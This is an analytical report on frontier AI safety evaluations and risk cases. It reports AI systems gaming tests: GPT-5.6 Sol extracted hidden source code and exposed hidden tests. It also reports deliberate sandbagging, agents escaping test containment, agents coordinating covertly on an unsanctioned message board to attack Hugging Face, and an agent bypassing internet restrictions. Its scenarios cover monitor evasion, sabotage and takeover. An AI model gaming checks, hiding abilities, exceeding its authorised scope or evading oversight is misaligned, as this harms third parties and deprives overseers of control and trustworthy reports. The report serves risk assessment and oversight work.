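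| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect budgets that were already large. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. McFadyen and colleagues caution that even a flat curve may reflect their set-up, since a different scaffold might have made better use of the extra tokens.

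In cybersecurity, all ten models that attempted AISI's 71 small hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete four times in five, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

AISI also found that models need more computation for tasks that take people longer. A fixed computation budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks, which often matter most for severe harm. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to take over its simulated company network, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

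Sometimes the extra computation a model needs to pass a test would cost very little. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18.8 percentage points more of the Cybench hacking puzzles when it could spend more than 80 cents on each. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had usually finished by then. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack costs thousands of dollars, and a criminal group prepared to pay that much would not limit a model to 80 cents of computation.

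Letting a model submit more than one answer also raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues found average gains of 6 to 17 points across the five tests, counting a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. The threat model determines which figure is more relevant. A hacker often learns immediately whether an attack has worked, while a novice growing a virus may wait days and still misread the result.

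Further training takes the most effort. OpenAI tried it in August 2025 on gpt-oss, a model it planned to release for anyone to download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as good as possible at hacking puzzles and at threat-related biology tasks, for which it could browse the web. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company therefore concluded that the larger version had not reached High even after this training.

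This is unusually strong support for the elicitation premise, since few attackers could train a model better than OpenAI can. But it covers only the methods available in August 2025, and people can keep retraining a downloaded model for years with newer ones.

### Deliberate underperformance

The results of all this effort could mislead testers if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

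A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, and two after another 80 hours with permission to train the models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

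Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an assessor who wants an upper bound can train the model on a correct example and use the higher score, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

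That remedy has limits. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models that underperform unless given a password than in models that come to underperform on their own. Their tasks also had clear right answers, and examples from other kinds of task did not restore performance. Testers would therefore need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task or something very close to it. They may not have one for a novel weapon or for research that no one has yet done.

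### Models that recognise tests

A model could underperform selectively if it knew when people were testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in an experimental training run and 20.6% later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds that reasoning about tests and grading rose similarly across successive versions of OpenAI's o3. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that verbalized awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

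These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest of each company's models scored highest of that company's models.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it or deliberately failing it. To hide an ability, it would also need some disposition to do so and enough skill to leave no evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that, in open models, detecting a test is only weakly linked to behaving differently during it, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model. In the tests on OpenAI's models, the o3 versions rarely went openly against the grader's stated preference. GPT-5.5 did so markedly more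 often, but only when testers put the preference in the user's message.

High awareness is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. But it does weaken the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else, so testers need independent evidence that the model is trying. METR looked for such evidence in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign of a plan to underperform. In earlier trials, METR's monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

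How reassuring is a clean search? Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion, that the search would catch a sandbagging model 79% of the time, and that it never accuses an honest one. A clean result then lowers the suspicion to about 2%:

(0.10 × 0.21) / (0.10 × 0.21 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

If a sandbagging model would reveal its plan in writing only half the time, the search catches it about 40% of the time, and finding nothing lowers the probability of sandbagging only to about 6%. METR called its evidence on this point weak. It relied more on the model's scores matching results on other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations, and on the view that a fairly unreliable model would struggle to deceive testers consistently.

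### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was the main problem with a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) ran the model on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would decide its score.

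| How METR could treat the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative at this level of ability. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

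Seven months earlier, the choice of whether to count cheating as success had hardly mattered. METR's reviewers found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting them as successes raised the model's time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR would have reached the same conclusion with either figure.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It inferred from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This supports METR's conclusion only if the best existing models were well short of automating AI research, a premise METR did not state in its summary.

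This is reasonable as a best estimate, because a sudden leap to full automation is unlikely if every other benchmark shows a modest improvement. But the argument depends on comparison with other models, which becomes less reassuring as those models approach the threshold. It also depends on the developer's scores, which could share a flaw with METR's own tests if the model cheated on both. And a trend across earlier models is poor evidence that a new model hasn't departed from it.

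OpenAI gave METR fairly deep access, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But it said a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to evade detection. Testers would then need access to the developer's training and monitoring systems to tell whether a clean record reflected good behavior or evasion.

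### How long a result stays valid

Whether a capability is reachable depends on how far it can improve before the assessment expires. METR's November 2025 report gives two growth rates for time horizons, which doubled about every seven months over the longer record and about every four months more recently. Its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two trends and was statistically consistent with both.

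Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 10 hours and believes a model becomes dangerous at 25 hours, a threshold invented for this example. The developer wants its assessment to stay valid for six months. By then the horizon will be about 28 hours if it doubles every four months (10 × 2^(6/4)), or about 18 hours if it doubles every seven (10 × 2^(6/7)).

| Doubling time | Horizon after six months | Time until it reaches 25 hours | Highest starting point that lasts six months |
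|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 hours | 5.3 months | 8.8 hours |
| 7 months | 18 hours | 9.3 months | 13.8 hours |

The same test result supports a six-month assessment at the slower rate but not at the faster one. The last column shows a level below the dangerous one that the developer could use as an alert threshold, at which it starts to prepare safeguards or tests more closely. Re-testing every three months would let the developer raise this threshold to about 15 hours on the four-month trend, because the capability would have less time to grow between tests.

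The margin also has to cover measurement error. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.2 times its best estimate. Allowing for an error of that size lowers the alert threshold for a six-month assessment on the faster trend from 8.8 hours to about 4. A test with too small a budget needs an even larger margin. The sevenfold difference AISI found between small and large budgets equals about 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

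Frequent re-testing has practical limits. Nine of the twelve policies METR compared covered how often to test, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR had not yet published a time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a developer whose models are near that level can't easily tell how much margin remains.

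METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a worked example of setting an upper bound on the capabilities of future models. METR repeatedly resampled its past data to get a range of growth rates and starting points. It then assumed OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for either danger it was assessing: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can sustain itself outside human control.

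The bound covered only OpenAI's models and held only without a major breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities and that METR had received any methods known to greatly improve its performance. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at roughly 11 hours and Claude Mythos higher.

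It is hard to tell whether the forecast was right, even for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared a few weeks after the six months ended, and its horizon was either well below 20 hours or far above it, depending on how cheating is treated.

The estimated trend also depends on the test. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. AISI found that the recent trend in its hacking exercises was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that extrapolates from tests with small token budgets may therefore underestimate both the current capability and its rate of growth.

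Some forecasts have quickly proved too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a prediction about models' ability to solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would make their plans harder to monitor. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters had expected the time horizon for such tasks to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, although they had few tasks left that were hard enough to measure it.

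One response is to date each conclusion explicitly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR limited this finding to a single month, expected it to change substantially in the coming months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. For this kind of risk, METR (2026) considers such periodic assessments of a company much more promising than testing one model on its release day, because a model can cause harm inside a company before release.

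### When to say "absent", "not found" or "cannot tell"

Testers can justifiably call a capability "absent" only when the evidence supports an upper bound on what the model can do. They should have tried further training as well as prompts and tools, raised the budget until the score stopped improving, and made enough attempts to rule out a success rate that is low but still useful. The model should fail tasks that are clearly easier than causing the harm, even after training on correct examples. The verdict should state a confidence level and an expiry date. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes closest to this standard among the cases here, at least for the methods available in August 2025. Its biology result is less secure than its cyber result because nobody could test the full biological harm.

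"Not found" is the right verdict when competent testers looked for the capability and the model failed, but one of the premises needed for an upper bound is missing. AISI's first result on Cooling Tower was an accurate "not found", and the later success did not contradict it.

An assessor should say "cannot tell" when the results are compatible with opposite conclusions, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, or when a model has reached the top of a test. The remedy is better tests, and until they exist the developer has to decide without knowing the answer. This verdict applies only to a particular claim about the model. METR could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or 270, but it had other evidence about whether the model could automate AI research. That evidence justified calling the capability unlikely, but not absent.

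## Can a list of pathways be complete enough?

Showing that a model lacks a capability is reassuring only if the harm requires that capability. In 2025, Google DeepMind tried to identify abilities that every route to a certain harm requires, and to show that its model lacked at least one of them. Anthropic has instead listed the routes and argued that each is unlikely. Either argument can fail if it overlooks a single route.

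### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) set out DeepMind's safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims, which would have been much harder. It made an inability argument about the model's use inside the company:

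1. To cause severe harm there, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and top human-level stealth.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about its own position, such as where it is running and who oversees it. Stealth is its ability to reach a goal without alerting its overseers.

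DeepMind based the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. Oversight of staff has historically been good enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as skilled as those people to do the same. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited agreement among experts. It considered three ways harm might begin: sabotage of code, research, and people's decisions.

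DeepMind built five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests to show that the model lacked at least one ability. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In the awareness tests, it has to work out something about its own set-up and change it to reach a goal. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model had no successes in 50 trials on eight of the eleven awareness tests. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests, and DeepMind called its stealth performance moderate overall.

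The argument only needs the model to lack one of the two abilities, so it can survive a mistake in one set of tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that DeepMind is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness, and that errors in the two judgements are independent. It can then be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one. But if it is only 80% confident that severe harm requires both abilities, the argument as a whole supports about 79% confidence in its conclusion (0.80 × 0.99). Better tests of the model can't fix this, because most of the remaining doubt is about the routes to harm. Raising confidence in each judgement about the model to 99% would add less than one percentage point.

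### What the external reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on it when deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees,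 some of whom maintain software that billions of people use.

The reviewers found the test results only weak evidence that the model would lack the two abilities in real use, partly because nine of the eleven awareness tests checked for essentially the same insight. The reviewers' own analysis of pathways is more relevant to whether DeepMind's threat model is complete.

| Route to severe harm | Must the model be misaligned? | Does it need stealth and awareness? | The reviewers' view of its plausibility |
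|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens safety tools it helps to build, and a later model exploits the gaps | Yes | Awareness probably, stealth generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand or control their own systems | No | Neither | High without strong oversight |
| A model attacks systems on its own initiative | Yes | Less of both than DeepMind assumed | From low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
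| An employee gives a model too much access or a badly chosen task | No | Helpful but not necessary | Moderate without further safeguards |

In the third route, the model gets help from the software around it, which supplies instructions, stores memories between sessions and connects the model to tools. The software may therefore give the model facts about its situation that it could not have worked out alone, and a series of steps that each look harmless may together cause harm. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, so its tests could correctly find that the model lacked both abilities even if the complete system had enough of each.

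DeepMind had anticipated part of this. It listed among its doubts that AI agents may work too fast for human overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than people do, and receive weaker oversight because close supervision is expensive. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither measured these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

### How far accidents refute the claim

Barrett and colleagues also looked for cases in which people caused severe harm without stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change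 that nobody had hidden.

By the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, CrowdStrike's outage was a severe harm but Knight Capital's loss was not. DeepMind's diagram of the argument includes the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and the outage contradicts that premise as written.

DeepMind needs a narrower premise, that people who *intend* severe harm cannot cause it under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. An accident is not a direct counter-example. Companies have defences against malice, such as background checks and investigations, that do nothing about honest mistakes. Most faulty updates also do little damage, and a saboteur would have to find one that does a lot.

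Still, the accidents weaken even the narrower premise. A deliberately harmful update can look like a careless one until it has done damage. A saboteur who needs only one change approved and doesn't mind being caught afterwards needs much less stealth than one who must stay hidden for months. That makes DeepMind's stealth requirement doubtful for sudden, one-off harm. This objection matters less for harms that require long concealment, such as gaining lasting control of a company's systems.

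The reviewers mention a closer example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one of its traders had hidden. He was an insider under ordinary oversight, he acted on purpose, and the loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. They do not consider his concealment top human-level stealth. But he was apparently trying to make money for the bank, so even this case was not sabotage.

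The verdict also depends on which claim DeepMind was making. The text of its paper repeatedly refers to severe harm "via scheming", but the main claim in the diagram isn't limited to scheming. The reviewers understood DeepMind to mean the broader claim, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a fair counter-example to the broader claim, since an AI model could make the same kind of mistake. DeepMind could avoid the counter-example by limiting its claim to scheming, but it would then need a separate argument about mistakes.

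DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. The reviewers noticed that the safety case covered only whether a model could scheme. DeepMind addresses that gap in other research, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, which is about whether models would scheme. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reworked the safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, applying it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. These critics expect any future version of the case to drop the inability argument, but DeepMind has not conceded the point.

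### Anthropic's lists of sabotage pathways

Anthropic assesses each pathway separately instead of relying on one ability that every route needs. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report listed nine pathways and argued that each contributed little to the risk. Early in 2026, a second report took the same approach to Claude Opus 4.6, with eight pathways.

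METR reviewed the reports in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and gave a separate verdict on each pathway.

| Does this pathway contribute little risk? | METR on Opus 4 | METR on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Underperforming broadly on safety research | Agree | Mostly agree |
| Sabotaging particular safety projects | Agree | Agree |
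| Planting hidden weaknesses in code to help later models | Agree | Agree |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Agree | Mostly agree |
| Leaking information to sabotage the developer | Agree | Not on the list |
| Escaping and operating independently | Agree | Agree |
| Running inside the company without authorisation | Agree | Agree |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Agree | Agree |
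| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Agree | Mostly agree |

METR also assessed whether low risk on every listed pathway means low risk overall, which is true only if the list is complete enough. In both reviews, METR agreed that it does and found no significant fault in the reasoning. But this verdict takes up one line in a table, and neither review describes an independent search for more pathways. The 2026 review also doesn't explain why the list no longer includes leaks, though there may be a good reason, such as overlap with other pathways.

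The reports also contain general claims that don't depend on the list. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, that tests had found no evidence of such goals, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests, and that limits on its abilities made ambitious harm very difficult. These claims make an incomplete list less worrying, at least for deliberate sabotage, because unlisted routes that require dangerous goals carry little risk if the model has no such goals.

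METR's main disagreements were about the general claims. It was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after follow-up questions.

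METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence against common, visible failures, but much weaker evidence against rare ones or against sabotage whose effects would appear only in a later model, as in several of Anthropic's pathways.

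The reviews found some missing routes and assumptions. In 2025, METR pointed out that a model could slow safety research by steering a team towards less useful work, as well as by doing the work badly. In 2026, it wanted Anthropic to add an assumption that no other major developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. It also objected that an early draft about Opus 4.6 seemed to assume misalignment would not spread among copies of the model outside the company, but withdrew this objection after Anthropic revised the draft.

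A different Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report, had a larger gap. Its section on automated research argued that there was little danger that Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Such routes are easy to miss because someone who defines a danger by its most extreme form may not look for milder forms that lead to the same outcome.

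METR had more access than the DeepMind reviewers. Anthropic showed it the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and responded to more than two dozen questions. In return, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR reports that it rephrased only one minor issue to protect confidential information, and that it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. External review is not yet routine. Mowshowitz notes that the trust that can request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had not done so.

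### What people had foreseen before the Hugging Face attack

Mowshowitz also notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems the next day.

The attack had taken place from 11 to 13 July, during a test of OpenAI models' hacking ability. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

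Several people had described parts of this beforehand.

| What happened | Who had described it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Models got out of a closed test environment | OpenAI in April 2025, and the DeepMind reviewers in April 2026 | When models would be able to do it |
| Agents carried out a long attack without human direction | OpenAI, which made long-range autonomy a Research Category | Much of the threat model, which OpenAI considered immature |
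| Many agents worked together | The DeepMind reviewers | Whether such agents could yet communicate |
| Agents broke rules to learn about a test's scoring | METR, on a much smaller scale, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | Whether models would attack an outside company to do so |

The DeepMind reviewers came closest, less than three months before the attack. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment with far more access than it needs, and the agent ends up outside the company's control. They considered this moderately plausible without extra security. They thought the agent would need hacking ability and long-range planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but weren't essential. Elsewhere, they warned that many copies of a model, each with limited access, could together do things that no single copy could.

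However, they were writing about Google and did not combine the two ideas. None of the accounts in the table describes hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company during a test. The parts were foreseeable and mostly foreseen, but the combination and its scale were not. OpenAI also did not foresee the timing, and it was not monitoring the run because it had underestimated the model.

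Hindsight makes these matches look better than they are, because anyone who writes enough vague scenarios will eventually describe something that happens. A fairer test is whether the description pointed to a specific action the company could have taken in advance. OpenAI's warning about models bypassing sandboxes passes, since the obvious response is to monitor highly capable models whenever they are in a sandbox. The reviewers' scenario also passes, because it suggests checking how much access a test environment actually provides. The warning about cooperating agents is less useful, because the reviewers proposed little beyond evaluating whether agents could communicate.

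The attack is also relevant to DeepMind's stealth requirement, though it involved another company's models. The agents didn't need to evade a monitor that was not running, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. The reviewers had noted at the start of their work that a model needs no stealth where monitoring is ineffective. But the attack was not a catastrophe, so it tests only the early steps of a route to severe harm. It shows that ordinary oversight can fail to stop models from leaving a test, but not whether oversight would also fail before a much worse outcome.

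Anthropic's general claims would not have covered this event well. An agent can try to learn how a test is scored without having coherent, dangerous goals, so an argument that a model lacks such goals doesn't rule the behaviour out. It is debatable whether the behaviour belongs on a list of sabotage pathways, since Anthropic counts only actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. But a developer that wants to prevent such attacks needs a list that includes them.

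### What had changed by November

OpenAI changed its procedures faster than it changed its published list of risks. By mid-November it had extended its monitoring and introduced safety cases and new safety reviews, but it had apparently not yet replaced the 2025 framework, so long-range autonomy was still formally a Research Category.

On 20 September, despite the changes OpenAI had already made, an agent in a training run again got past restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The route was already known by then, but adding a pathway to a list after an incident does not by itself make the safeguards work.

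The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured a related danger in simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software or services they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked, and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and no real systems at risk, so the figures don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

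The result is surprising because OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The two findings may come from different kinds of task. They can also both be true, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol attempts an out-of-scope attack in 60% of runs and completes a tenth of those attempts, while Astra attempts one in 40% of runs and completes three quarters. Astra would then complete an attack in 30% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol. A developer that tracked only how often its models attempted such attacks would report an improvement, even though completed attacks had risen fivefold.

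Unlike the July incident, these simulations also give an assessor a rate that testers can measure again for the next model. Once "an agent attacks a third party while doing an authorised task" is on the list, a developer can check whether a new safeguard lowers that rate.

### Ways to check a list

No method can prove that a list of pathways is complete, but some can reveal gaps. A list deserves more trust if several of these methods reveal none. The most direct method is to have a second team draw up its own list before it sees the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order because people who read the developer's analysis first tend to stay within its framing. They also suggest that each reviewer work alone before the group discussion.

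If two teams list pathways independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If a developer lists 10 pathways and a second team lists 8, with 5 pathways on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. The teams have found 13 between them, so about three are missing.

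This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find, but experts share training and read the same papers, and both teams are likely to miss an obscure pathway. Google DeepMind, for example, identified weapons scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts. A second team would probably use much of the same literature and might consult some of the same people. Pathways are also hard to count, since one team may list as a single pathway what another lists as three. A small overlap still shows that at least one list has serious gaps, but a large overlap may mean only that the teams think alike.

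Counter-examples work best against a general claim such as DeepMind's. A reviewer needs to find only one route to severe harm that doesn't require the supposedly necessary ability. The search takes little effort, because the examples can come from other industries and can involve people as well as machines. As the CrowdStrike case shows, someone then has to check whether the example meets the claim's exact terms, including its definition of harm and whether the cause was deliberate.

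Assessors should also try combining the pathways already on the list. The reviewers point out that DeepMind's policy treats misuse, AI research and misalignment as separate categories, so it leaves out a person misusing a misaligned model. The July attack combined a containment failure, cooperation between agents and an attempt to learn about a test's scoring. Ten pathways make 45 pairs, which a small team could review in a few days, but adding combinations of three raises the total to 165.

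Incident review compares the list with what has happened. For each incident or near miss, a developer can ask whether the list included the route, whether anyone had judged it too unlikely to matter, and whether the safeguards assigned to it were running. In July, OpenAI would have answered mostly yes to the first question and no to the last. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to do more to document incidents and share them with reviewers. Without such records, a company that reports no concerning incidents may not have looked hard enough.

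Developers should also keep a record of the pathways they reject, with the reason, the date and the evidence that would reopen the question. OpenAI's Research Categories partly do this by listing risks that the company does not fully track. Anthropic could have used such a record to explain what happened to leaks. If a developer rejects a pathway because agents cannot yet communicate with one another, staff will also know from the entry to watch for that ability. The reviewers recommend something similar, a log of hazards with causes, consequences and an argument for its completeness. In their later paper, Barrett and colleagues would also have the person who approves a release write down what they do not understand about the system and whether it matters.

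Four person-months is a long review in an industry where OpenAI went from its first doubts about Astra to a public release in under four weeks. METR finished its updated review of the Opus 4.6 report in about three weeks, but the model was already in public use. But much of the pathway analysis could begin before a model exists, because many routes depend on things the company already knows: who will use the model, which systems it will reach, who can stop it and what its test environments connect to.

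## Can long-run catastrophic scenarios be modelled and checked?

A developer can change what a test environment connects to and find out within weeks whether its agents still escape. No such check exists for the scenarios that worry many researchers most, in which AI systems far more capable than current ones take power from people over years or decades. Nobody can test those systems because they don't exist yet. The takeover itself can't be safely run as an experiment, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to investigate it.

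People also respond as a scenario unfolds, which can make a reasonable forecast wrong. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. He thinks early AI failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, any of which would change the later steps of the scenario.

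### Carlsmith's six premises

The report Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they would gain from power over people.

His main worry is that systems like these may seek power whatever their purpose, because power helps with almost any objective. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't spread on purpose.

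Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe into six premises about the world by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
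| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

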